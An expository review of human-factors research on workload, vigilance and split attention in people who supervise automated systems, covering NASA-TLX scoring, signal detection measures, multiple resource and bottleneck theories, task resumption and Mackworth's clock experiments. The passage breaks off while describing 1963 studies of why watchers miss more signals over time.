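# Split attention and cognitive overload in workers who supervise automated systems

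## What supervising a machine asks of a worker, and how the strain is measured

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed. Airline pilots, power-plant operators and safety drivers in self-driving test cars all do this work. So does a software developer who gives a programming job to an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task of many steps with little human input) and reads what it produces. The work is often physically light, but it can tire people badly and demand more attention than they have, especially when they supervise several machines or have other duties.

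Airline pilots traditionally have four duties: controlling the aircraft, navigating, talking to air traffic control and managing the aircraft's systems. Modern airliners fly and land mostly by themselves, and onboard software calculates fuel consumption and the best trajectory. Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues (2026), in *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit*, observe that automation may not change the priority of these duties but does change how much of each the pilot does in person. It also adds work, because a pilot who manages several interacting assistance systems has to know how each one behaves.

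A pilot who supervises automation still has four tasks: watching, judging, intervening and taking over. Watching means monitoring instruments that nearly always show what they should. Judging means deciding whether an odd reading points to a real problem, a faulty sensor or nothing at all. Intervening means correcting the automation while leaving it on, for instance by dialling in a new heading. Taking over means switching it off and flying by hand. Takeovers are rare and usually come at a bad moment, because they are needed when the automation has failed or has met conditions it wasn't designed for.

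How much of a task falls to the worker depends on what the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides tasks into the four stages that most later researchers use: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Software for reading hospital scans, for example, gathers information when it fetches a patient's earlier scans and lines them up with the new one. It analyses that information if it marks a suspicious shadow, chooses an action if it recommends a biopsy, and carries the action out if it books the biopsy.

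The degree of automation is how much of this sequence the machine does. At a low degree, the radiologist still makes the diagnosis but has better material to work from. At a high degree, the radiologist receives a finished decision and has to work out the reasons for it. More generally, Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

### Terms for load and attention

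Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up, though definitions vary. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, cite a count of 68 definitions in the literature. Some treat workload as a property of the task, others as the person's effort or the resulting performance. Under the share-of-capacity definition, cognitive overload occurs when demands exceed capacity, so that performance falls or the person drops tasks. Underload occurs when demand is so low that attention drifts and responses slow.

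Roques, Keriven Serpollet and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Assessment of Mental Workload During Complex Human–Machine Interaction*, treat overload and underload as the two ends of one range. Where a person falls on it depends on the ratio of demands to the resources the person believes are available. Supervisors can cross this range quickly. A pilot is close to underload during an hour of uneventful cruise, but an engine failure can bring overload within seconds.

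Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for signals that are rare and unpredictable. The longer people watch, the more they tend to miss signals or to detect them slowly. Theories of limited attention try to explain this decline, which is called the vigilance decrement. Situation awareness is perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An air traffic controller with good situation awareness knows where two aircraft are and that they will be too close in three minutes. Situation awareness has no consistent relationship with workload. In a survey of 550 studies, *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) noted that different studies had found a positive correlation between the two, a negative correlation or none.

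Automation bias is following a system's advice instead of seeking out and weighing the information oneself. For example, a doctor might accept the software's "no fracture" without looking properly at the image. A related concept, automation complacency, concerns how often people check a system at all.

In this report, "split attention" means dividing attention among several tasks, displays or machines, at once or in quick alternation, as an operator does with four screens and a ringing phone. Researchers on instruction use the phrase more narrowly, for having to combine separate sources of information when neither makes sense alone. For example, a student with a geometry diagram on one page and its explanation on another must remember part of the text while looking for the matching part of the diagram, and tends to learn less than a student whose explanation is printed on the diagram. Merging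 the two doesn't help when the diagram is clear without the text, because the text only adds clutter.

The split-attention effect found in research on instruction matters for the layout of supervisors' screens. Suppose an alarm list gives a valve's number, but the plant diagram showing that valve is on another display. At every alarm, the operator has to remember the number and search for the valve, which takes a little extra effort. A designer can remove that effort by putting the alarm beside the valve, but an operator supervising two plants would still have to divide attention between them.

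### Scoring a watcher's decisions

A supervisor's performance is hard to score because for long stretches the right response is to do nothing. Researchers describe it with terms from signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1940s and 1950s. A hit is a real fault that the worker reports, and a miss is one that the worker does not report. When there is no fault, a report is a false alarm and no report is a correct rejection.

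Two separate things lie behind these counts. Sensitivity is how well the worker can tell faults from sound cases, and the response criterion is how much evidence the worker wants before reporting one. To calculate them, one converts the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into *z*-scores, that is, positions on a bell curve in standard deviations from its middle. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is *z*(hit rate) minus *z*(false-alarm rate). The criterion, *c*, is minus one half of the sum of the same two *z*-scores. A positive *c* means reluctance to report. (The formulas assume that the evidence from faulty and from sound cases follows two bell curves of equal width, which real data may not.)

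The invented figures below are for an inspector who checks 1,000 parts, of which 100 are faulty.

| Inspector's state | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 84 | 16 | 144 | 756 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| More reluctant to report | 50 | 50 | 21 | 879 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Less able to see faults | 50 | 50 | 144 | 756 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This inspector misses 50 faults whether the cause is reluctance or poor discrimination, but the two need different remedies. A manager might cure reluctance by making false alarms less embarrassing, whereas an inspector who can no longer see the faults needs a rest or a better display. The percentage of correct decisions hides the problem, because the reluctant inspector is right about 929 parts in 1,000, up from 840 at the start of the shift, but misses three times as many faults. The percentage is even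 more misleading when faults are much rarer than one in ten, as they usually are in automated systems.

### Asking the worker: NASA-TLX

Detection scores don't measure how hard the worker had to try, so researchers most often use a questionnaire to find out. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988) drew on 16 experiments, from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation, in which people rated ten factors that might contribute to workload. The resulting questionnaire has six scales.

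In the full procedure in NASA's manual, a person marks each scale on a line with 20 equal intervals, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. From each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the person also picks the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picks it, from 0 to 5. Multiplying each rating by its weight, adding up the products and dividing by 15 gives the overall score.

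| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning, controlling | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure from the pace of the task | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | Success in reaching the goals (0 good, 100 poor) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work | 55 | 3 | 165 |
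| Frustration | Irritation, stress and discouragement against contentment | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| **Total** | | **275** | **15** | **905** |

The weighted score is 905 divided by 15, or 60.3, while the plain average of the six ratings is 45.8. The weighted score is higher because this operator gave no weight to physical demand, which they rated low, and the most weight to mental demand, which they rated high.

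Most researchers now leave the weights out. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) describes the unweighted version, "Raw TLX", as common practice because weighting takes time and brings no clear benefit. Hart's survey gives some support to that view. In 29 comparisons, the raw version was sometimes more sensitive than the original, sometimes less and sometimes equally sensitive. But the two versions can give quite different numbers. When Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) gave the full procedure to seven people in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, the same ratings averaged 65 with weights and 52 without. The sample is too small to show which version is better, but the difference does show that a weighted score from one study is not comparable with a raw score from another.

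The NASA-TLX's performance scale runs from good to poor, while its other five scales run from low to high. Taylor (2026), in *Tipping the Scales*, found that this reversal contributes to confusion and wrong answers. The scores are also not proportional to workload. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60. They also cite a review of 556 papers in which scores centred on 42, and two samples of people who scored 12 and 15 while only waiting. Hart, who helped to create the scale, wrote that researchers were a long way from a "redline", a score above which workload is too high whatever the task. A NASA-TLX score can therefore help show which of two versions of a job has the higher workload, but it cannot by itself establish that a worker is overloaded.

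People usually fill in the rating form after the task, when they may remember the worst minute as easier than it was. In two of NASA's simulator experiments, ratings given later with a visual replay of the task agreed closely with ratings given on the spot, so a delay need not make ratings unreliable if something reminds people of the task.

### Spare capacity, eyes, heart and brain

A secondary task measures workload by how much capacity the main job leaves over. The worker does the main job and also, for example, presses a button at every tone. Slower presses suggest that the main job is taking up more capacity. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) explain in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* that the response to the tone can slow while performance on the main job holds steady, so the strain becomes visible before anything goes wrong. But the tones add to the worker's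 load, which makes the method a poor fit for a real control room.

Body sensors record continuously without interrupting the work. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (Diarra, Theurel and Paty, 2025) covers 35 studies of people in real or near-real working conditions. Under heavier load, workers' pupils generally widened, they blinked less, and their gaze rested longer on each point. Their heart rate tended to rise, and the intervals between beats became more regular. Sixteen operators in an urban traffic control centre showed both heart changes as traffic grew denser. Eye tracking can also show whether a supervising operator looked at a failing instrument, but not whether the operator understood it.

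*Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods of measuring brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp, with very precise timing. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy shines light through the skull to measure blood oxygen near the brain's surface, which changes after nerve cells become active.

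All of these signals also respond to things other than mental workload. Climbing stairs and stress raise heart rate, and light changes pupil size. Diarra and colleagues report heart-rate changes of up to 50% in field studies, compared with at most 10% in laboratories, so a threshold set in the laboratory will not transfer to the workplace.

Data from the machine may indicate workload better than measurements of the worker's body. Roques and colleagues recorded helicopter pilots in a realistic simulator and trained a model to predict when they would rate their workload as high. Data on the aircraft's state and the pilots' use of the controls predicted this better than heart rate, breathing and eye movements did. This is useful for people who are flying by hand, but a supervisor who sits and watches uses few controls, so the machine records much less of what the supervisor does.

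### Why ratings and performance disagree

Hamann and colleagues tested many of these measures on the same people. Fourteen airline pilots spent about an hour in an Airbus A320 simulator, where they had to notice and correct departures from an altitude of 20,000 feet. Meanwhile, they heard new headings to dial in. In the easiest blocks, they entered each heading as soon as they heard it. In harder blocks, they entered the heading from one, two or three commands earlier, so they had to keep a running list in memory.

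The pilots' ratings of their workload rose at every step, from 1.2 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy with the headings fell clearly only at the hardest level, where it was 27 percentage points lower than at the easiest. Heart rate differed between the two easier levels and the two harder ones, but not within each pair. Difficulty had no detectable effect on eye movements or on reaction times to the altitude changes. The sample was small enough to hide modest effects, and the pilots' gaze may not have changed because they needed the same few instruments at every level. The gap between ratings and accuracy is harder to attribute to chance. Most likely, the pilots kept up their accuracy at the middle levels by working harder, which they reported in their ratings, and ran out of spare capacity only at the hardest level.

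Effort is one reason the two kinds of measure diverge. Boredom is another. Hart points out that a watch with almost nothing to do can feel extremely demanding. Babaei and colleagues note that the cause can also run the other way, since people may rate a task as heavier because they see themselves failing at it.

The disagreement extends beyond one simulator. Matthews and colleagues compared NASA-TLX ratings with ten measures of performance on tasks that needed close attention. People who reported a higher overall workload performed worse on only four of them. In the largest sample, 342 people on a 12-minute watch, sensitivity (*d′*) had a correlation of −0.01 with overall workload and −0.42 with people's ratings on the performance scale, where a high mark means poor. People who had done badly tended to rate their performance as poor, but they did not tend to report a higher overall workload.

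These figures compare one person with another, and people differ in how they use a rating scale. Matthews and colleagues find somewhat better agreement when researchers compare the same person under different conditions. When one operator reports a score of 70 and a colleague on the same desk reports 40, the gap may come from differences between the two people, but if one operator's score rises from 40 to 70 after the company installs a new system, the system is a much more likely cause.

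## Theories of limited attention and what they predict

Companies often automate a process because they regard its operators as slow and unreliable. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation can leave the operator with a harder and more important job. The paper is mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

She argues that designers automate whatever can be fully specified and leave the operator the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. The operator nearly always still has to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone who can.

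Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. When experienced operators move a plant to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly. Beginners overshoot, so the output swings to either side of the target. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching the system run may control the plant like a beginner. They also can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Faults call for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than usual even though lack of practice has weakened it.

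Taking over also requires knowing how the plant behaves. People most easily recall knowledge they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Those who controlled plants manually sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring and must act within a minute has to decide without that picture.

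Bainbridge thought monitoring was the task people do worst, though it looks easy. Citing Mackworth's experiments on long watches, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on something that hardly changes for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks slowly and the controller opens the inlet valve a little wider each hour, the level looks normal until the valve is fully open.

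The last step in Bainbridge's argument concerns decisions that a computer makes faster, and using more information, than a person could. No one can check such decisions as they happen, so the operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it, and Bainbridge called monitoring it "an impossible task".

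Bainbridge's paper is very short and rests more on reasoning than on data. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited it by late 2016, though this measures its influence rather than its accuracy. He also cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel that directly supports one step of the argument: people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automated one. Bainbridge states the half-hour limit too strongly, since detection in long watches typically falls fast at first and then more slowly, without reaching a point where watching becomes useless. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that perfect vigilance is impossible in principle. This claim is easier to defend than Bainbridge's, and it would also mean that designers can't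 rely on a person to catch every failure.

If practice keeps people competent, operators of the most reliable systems should perform worst when they have to take over, because they get the least practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

### When two tasks compete

Bainbridge's argument covers what happens to skill and watchfulness over hours and years. It doesn't explain why an operator can follow a diagram while listening to a colleague but not while reading an email. An influential theory in the early 1970s was that all tasks draw on one pool of mental effort, so any two tasks interfere if together they need too much of it. Researchers soon found pairs of tasks that didn't fit this theory, because making one harder didn't change performance on the other.

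Christopher Wickens compared the results of more than 50 studies and concluded that people have several pools. Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, sets out the resulting multiple resource theory, which sorts tasks along four dimensions:

- **Stage:** perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action.
- **Code:** spatial material, such as a map, uses different resources from words.
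- **Sense:** seeing uses different resources from hearing.
- **Visual channel:** focal vision, which reads text and recognises objects, is separate from ambient vision, which picks up movement and orientation across the whole visual field.

Two tasks interfere more when they are difficult and when they need the same resources. Horrey and Wickens (2003) turned this into a calculation in *Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference*. The analyst rates how much each task demands of each resource, from 0 upwards, and adds up the ratings. The analyst then pairs each resource that one task uses with each resource that the other uses, looks up a conflict value for each pair, and adds up those values. Conflict values run from 0.2 for resources with little in common to 0.8 for most identical ones, and reach 1.0 for two spoken responses because a person cannot say two things at once.

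Suppose a plant controller follows a diagram on a screen and adjusts valves with a mouse. This task uses focal vision, spatial thinking and manual responses. The controller must also handle messages from a maintenance crew, either by reading and typing or by listening and speaking. If each resource a task uses gets a demand rating of 1, the total demand is 6 whichever way the controller handles the messages, and only the conflict between the tasks differs. The tasks and ratings are invented, but the conflict values are the published ones.

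| Resource used for messages | Conflict with focal vision | Conflict with spatial thinking | Conflict with manual response | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reading and typing* | | | | |
| Focal vision | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Verbal thinking | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Manual response | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| **Total** | | | | **5.2** |
| *Listening and speaking* | | | | |
| Hearing words | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
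| Verbal thinking | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Spoken response | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| **Total** | | | | **3.8** |

Moving the messages to speech cuts the conflict by about a quarter but can't eliminate it, because the controller still has to think about what the crew said. The totals only rank the two arrangements. They don't show that 3.8 is safe or that 5.2 is dangerous.

Horrey and Wickens tested the model on 25 people in a driving simulator, who read back phone numbers while driving on three kinds of road. The numbers appeared near the driver's line of sight or low on the console, or came through the speakers. The model accounted for 85% of the variation in how much driving slowed people's responses to the numbers, and for 98% of the variation in how much the numbers slowed their reactions to hazards. The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks, because hazards were rare and there were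 only three data points to fit. The model accounted for 2% of the variation in lane keeping. Horrey and Wickens attribute this to drivers protecting their steering at the expense of the other tasks. Wickens adds that ambient vision, which this version of the model did not treat separately, lets people stay in lane while they glance down.

Both explanations are plausible, but they also show the theory's main weakness. It predicts how much two tasks will interfere in total, but predicting which one will suffer requires a further assumption about priorities. People often prioritize poorly at work. Wickens notes that sounds tend to pull attention away from whatever a person is looking at, so the controller who hears the crew's messages may neglect the diagram more often, despite the lower conflict score. The theory is also of little use when demand is below capacity, as it is for a controller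 watching a single quiet screen.

### One decision at a time

Rival theories hold that, for some kinds of thinking, people don't divide their capacity between tasks at all. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, reviewed experiments in which people must respond quickly to each of two signals that arrive close together. The shorter the gap between the signals, the longer people take to respond to the second. This happens even when one signal is a sound and the other a light, and when one response is spoken and the other is a key press. Pashler concluded that choosing a response is a bottleneck, meaning that people can't do it for two tasks at once.

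He compares the bottleneck to a bank with one teller. A customer who dawdles at the window delays the next customer by the same amount. But a customer waiting in line can spend longer filling out a deposit slip without leaving the bank any later.

Suppose an operator needs 0.2 seconds to recognise an alarm, 0.4 to decide what to do and 0.2 to press a button, so a lone alarm gets a response in 0.8 seconds. On the bottleneck account, if a second alarm sounds 0.1 seconds after the first, the operator recognises it at 0.3 seconds but can't start deciding about it until 0.6 seconds, when the first decision is finished. The response comes at 1.2 seconds, 1.1 seconds after the second alarm sounded. If the second alarm is faint and takes an extra 0.2 seconds to recognise, the response comes no later, because the operator recognises it while still deciding about the first. If people instead shared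 one pool of capacity among everything they were doing, the faint alarm would add to the load and slow them down.

Experiments with faint signals have produced the results the bottleneck account predicts. The account also predicts that carrying out a response, once chosen, should delay the next task very little. In one experiment, requiring three key presses instead of one for the first response lengthened that response by 489 milliseconds but delayed the response to the other task by only 64. Retrieving something from memory, however, does have to wait until the bottleneck is free.

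Recognising familiar things does not seem to pass through the bottleneck. People could search a display for a target almost as accurately while choosing a response to a tone as when the two tasks were well separated in time. This implies that a supervisor can watch for a familiar warning while thinking about something else. The bottleneck should cause difficulty when two machines need decisions at the same time, or when spotting a fault takes more than recognition, such as comparing two similar readings.

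Outside the laboratory the two theories are hard to tell apart. If a worker gives more priority to one task and the other gradually gets worse, the worker could be sharing a resource between them or switching rapidly back and forth, and over several minutes the two would look the same. Pashler argues that it would be misleading to say that two people share a plumber all day if he spends the morning at one house and the afternoon at the other. Pashler's evidence comes mostly from tasks that take under a second and that people had practised only modestly, and he allows that some sharing may still occur. Wickens regards the bottleneck as a special case of his own theory, in which the resource for choosing responses is very scarce. On either theory, giving the controller messages by voice relieves the eyes and hands, but if Pashler is right, no change of display will let the controller make two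 decisions at once.

### Picking up a suspended task

People who can't do two jobs together alternate between them, but switching also impairs performance. Monsell's *Task switching* (2003) reviewed experiments in which people alternated between simple tasks. They were slower and usually made more errors straight after a switch. Time to prepare reduced this effect, known as the switch cost, but didn't eliminate it. Part of the effect comes from the time needed to get ready for the new task, and part from continued interference by the old task's rules. An operator who turns from a panel where green means "running" to one where green means "safe to open" may need a moment to stop applying the first rule.

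Switch costs don't explain why people return from an interruption unable to remember what they were about to do. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argue that the mind has no special store in which unfinished goals wait their turn. Goals are ordinary memories, and the most active one directs what the person does. They give a goal's activation as

*m* = ln(*n* / √*T*),

where *n* is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind and *T* is the time since it was formed.

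Suppose an operator spends two seconds thinking about the goal "reopen valve 12 when the pressure drops". Altmann and Trafton assume one retrieval every tenth of a second, so *n* is 20 and the goal's activation is 2.6. The operator then turns to another machine and doesn't think about the valve again. Ten seconds after the operator first thought of the goal, its activation has dropped to 1.8, and after 32 seconds to 1.3. It drops more in the first eight seconds away than in the next 22. Any new goal that gets the same two seconds of thought starts at 2.6, so it guides what the operator does instead.

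The operator can take up the old goal again only if something reminds them of it. The reminder has to be present both when the operator leaves the task and when they return, because otherwise it never becomes linked to the goal in memory. A flashing valve symbol that appears only after the operator has left is therefore a poor reminder of the plan. A screen that looks the same for six machines is also a poor reminder, because it brings back the goals for all six.

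*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) tested the claim about fading. Twelve students programmed a simulated video recorder, and every few seconds the computer switched them to tracking a moving aeroplane symbol. They took an average of 1.55 seconds to make their first click after returning, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks when they weren't interrupted. In a second experiment, the interruptions lasted from 3 to 58 seconds. The fitted curve gives a return time of about 1.2 seconds after 3 seconds away, 1.5 after 13 seconds and 1.8 after 58. As predicted, the curve rises steeply and then flattens, somewhere around 15 to 25 seconds. The flattening may explain why some earlier researchers, who compared interruptions of 30 seconds or more, found that length made no difference.

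Experiments also support the part about reminders. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people who were solving a puzzle that involves moving discs in a set order. People resumed faster when they had a moment to prepare before the interruption, and more slowly when what they saw on their return had changed. In a companion series of experiments, Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people also took longer to resume after a more complex interruption. A switch cost alone would not predict these effects.

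The time lost in these experiments is tiny for someone moving among machines. At 0.6 seconds per return, a hundred returns an hour would add up to one minute. The larger danger is that the operator resumes at the wrong step, or never resumes at all. The theory also has a gap when applied to supervisors, because the video recorder waited while the students were away, whereas a supervised machine keeps working. An operator who comes back has to recover the old plan and then check whether it still makes sense, which could take much longer than two seconds for a complicated process. This rebuilding time is one limit on fan-out, the number of machines or agents one person can keep working effectively. The theory also doesn't explain how people choose where to go next. Theories of switching mostly deal with two tasks, and Wickens and colleagues (2015) developed their Strategic Task Overload Management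 model for choices among more than two.

### Why watchers miss more as time passes

Supervisors typically detect fewer faults as a watch goes on, even when they have only one screen to monitor, little happens on it, and they have no second task. Psychologists disagree about whether this decline, called the vigilance decrement, comes from having too much to do or too little. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) reviews the competing explanations.

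According to the depletion account, watching is hard work because the watcher has to compare each reading with a standard without a pause, which uses up mental resources faster than they recover. The best evidence for this view is that performance has often declined more steeply during more demanding watches, and that lack of sleep, which should leave people with fewer resources to begin with, makes the decline worse. The account also fits the high workload that people report after a watch in which hardly anything happened.

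The main difficulty with resource theory is that nobody has established what runs out. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls the theory "at best a qualitative and vague model". One candidate is glucose, which the brain uses for energy, but at least one study found that low blood sugar had no effect on sustained attention. Christie and Schrater have suggested that brain cells called astrocytes store a reserve of sugar, which the brain draws on when a task seems worth the effort. That could explain the result, but the idea is hard to test because people may or may not use the reserve, so it can account for both good and bad performance.

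According to the boredom account, performance declines during a watch because people have too little to do, rather than too much. They start responding without thinking, or their minds wander. In support of this, people have reported more off-task thoughts as a watch goes on, and some have done worse on an undemanding watch than on a similar one with a second task added. Making a task more varied or engaging has also improved performance, which is hard to explain if watching uses up a limited mental resource. But this account doesn't easily fit the evidence from harder watches. They should leave less room for daydreams, yet performance has often declined more steeply on them.

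Thomson and colleagues proposed in 2015 that a person's resources stay constant throughout a watch, and that the mind's natural state is to wander. Keeping resources on the task takes deliberate control, which weakens with time, so more of them go to other thoughts. Performance then declines sooner on a demanding watch because the task can spare fewer resources, and it declines on an easy one because nothing in the task pulls attention back. The account fits both sets of findings, but it needs a reason for control to weaken when no resource is running out. Thomson and colleagues suggest that people drift into less effortful ways of watching because they learn that targets are rare, an explanation the review describes as rather abstract. The direct evidence is thin. One study found a small correlation between the decline in control and the decline in detection, and another found no decline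 in control.

Opportunity cost theories offer a possible reason why performance declines during a watch. They propose that a watcher unconsciously weighs the value of continuing against the value of doing something else, and that the balance shifts toward the alternative when nothing happens. If so, performance should depend on what is at stake. Consistent with this, radiologists reading mammograms showed no loss of sensitivity over time in one study. Rewards offered during a watch have also improved performance, but only briefly. A purely motivational theory has difficulty explaining why the improvement fades, since the reward presumably keeps its value.

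A compromise theory predicts that workers perform best under moderate demand and worse when demand is very low or very high. One experiment found this pattern, but a later one did not always reproduce it. The theory is also too flexible to be of much use until someone can say in advance what level of demand is moderate for a particular job.

Peter Hancock has raised a more basic objection, that the decrement occurs because experimenters force people to watch a dull display. Studies of automated driving and military surveillance have found similar declines in more realistic settings. But Hancock's point still matters for supervisors, because they differ in how much they can set their own pace, take breaks or see a purpose in monitoring.

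Computational models have started to narrow the choice between theories by separating the reasons a watcher might miss a signal. The watcher might become less able to see it, become more reluctant to report it, or stop attending for a moment. Ordinary signal detection scores can fail to distinguish these. For example, an inspector who reports 84% of faulty parts and wrongly reports 16% of sound ones has a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2.0. If the inspector's attention lapses on a fifth of the parts, and lapses always mean no report, the two rates drop to 67% and 13%. The calculated *d′* then falls to about 1.6, although the inspector sees just as well as before when attending.

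*Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* describes a model that allows for such lapses. People judged whether a marker on a display had strayed outside two limits. In the model, their detection rate fell because of greater reluctance to report, lapses of attention and a change in how they guessed. An earlier study by McCarley and Yamani had also found a loss of sensitivity, but later work with the same approach found only greater reluctance and lapses. The later results count against the simplest depletion theory, in which tired people gradually lose the ability to tell signals from noise.

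In *Modeling Short-term Fatigue Decrements in the Successive/Simultaneous Discrimination Task*, Curley and Morris build on a model in which effortful thinking breaks down for very short periods, called microlapses, that are related to the decline in performance over time. They extend the model to two monitoring tasks that differ in how much people must hold in memory. A model of this kind can reproduce the decline, but it does not show which theory is correct, because a microlapse could reflect a shortage of resources, a wandering mind or a failure of control.

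### Capacity that shrinks when demand is low

Most of these theories treat a person's total capacity as fixed, at least over the length of a shift. In 2002, Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed that it is malleable and shrinks to match when a task demands little for a while. The person manages until demand suddenly rises, and then has less capacity to meet it than someone who had been busy all along. If so, an emergency could overload a supervisor at a level of demand that the same person would normally handle.

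The proposal is attractive because it explains why making a job easier can make people worse at it, without assuming that they were tired or thinking about something else. Young and Stanton supported it with a driving simulator study that varied how much of the driving was automated while people also did a visual side task. With more automation, people gave fewer correct answers per second spent looking at the side task, and the researchers took this as a sign of reduced capacity.

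That inference is the argument's weak point, because drivers with little else to do may take longer over a side task, which would lower the ratio without reducing their capacity. To show that capacity had shrunk, researchers would need to give people who had been idle a sudden heavy demand, make sure they were attending and trying hard, and still find that they performed worse than people who had been moderately busy. They would also have to rule out Bainbridge's explanation, that the idle group had lost track of what the system was doing.

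### Predictions that separate the theories

Nearly all the theories predict that a supervisor will sometimes miss a failure, so a missed failure is weak evidence for any one of them. These comparisons are more informative.

| Change in the situation | One prediction | A rival prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A second task moves from screen and keyboard to speech | Multiple resources: interference falls across the task | Bottleneck: looking and typing conflicts ease, but two decisions still queue |
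| An interruption lasts 15 seconds instead of 3 | Fading goals: people take longer to resume | Switch cost alone: resuming takes about the same time |
| A watch becomes more demanding | Depletion: detection declines faster | Boredom: detection declines more slowly, if the demand makes the watch more engaging |
| A reward arrives late in a watch | Depletion: little or no lasting recovery | Opportunity cost: recovery for as long as the reward is worth having |
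| An emergency follows a long quiet spell, and the person is alert and informed | Shrinking capacity: worse performance than after moderate work | Fixed capacity: equally good performance |
| Automation becomes more reliable | Bainbridge: worse takeovers, unless training replaces the lost practice | Stable skill: takeovers are rarer but no worse |

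## Laboratory experiments on long watches

Much of the evidence behind these theories comes from laboratory watches, which grew out of a wartime problem. British airmen hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay spent long flights watching a radar screen for small blips. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his results in 1948.

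### The clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar set with a simpler device. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and the watcher had to report the jump. This happened about 12 times per half hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, so watchers saw roughly 150 ordinary steps for every jump.

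The longest watch lasted two hours. The share of double jumps that people detected was about 10 percentage points lower after the first half hour, and it declined only gradually over the remaining hour and a half. Later experimenters found the same pattern with many other tasks. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

The level of performance varies much more than the shape of the curve. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces curves from three laboratories that each presented about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% of signals to about 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%. An employer therefore can't look up how much a worker will miss after an hour.

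Mackworth also varied the conditions. A half-hour break restored performance completely. When people watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone, the waiting alone lowered their detection. After an hour they received a single message urging them to try harder, and detection rose sharply. Mackworth also gave people a second display, on which an aircraft would supposedly enter a danger zone, and told them to expect more signals when it did, but they did no better.

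These results are hard to explain with any simple theory. If watching uses up something that only rest can replace, a telephone call shouldn't restore it. The danger zone should also have given people a reason to try, if that was all they lacked. Klein and Feltmate treat the call, like the rest break, as an interruption that people could hardly ignore. People also did worse while waiting for the call, an early sign that a second duty can take attention from a watch even when there is nothing yet to do.

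### Caution or a loss of sensitivity

In 1963, two pairs of researchers used signal detection theory to study why watchers miss more signals over time. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that watchers grew more cautious about reporting signals, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that they lost sensitivity (*d′*).

Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when a task combines a memory load with a fast stream of events. In a task with a memory load, which researchers call a successive task, the watcher has to compare each event with a remembered standard. In a simultaneous task, each event contains all the information needed to judge it.

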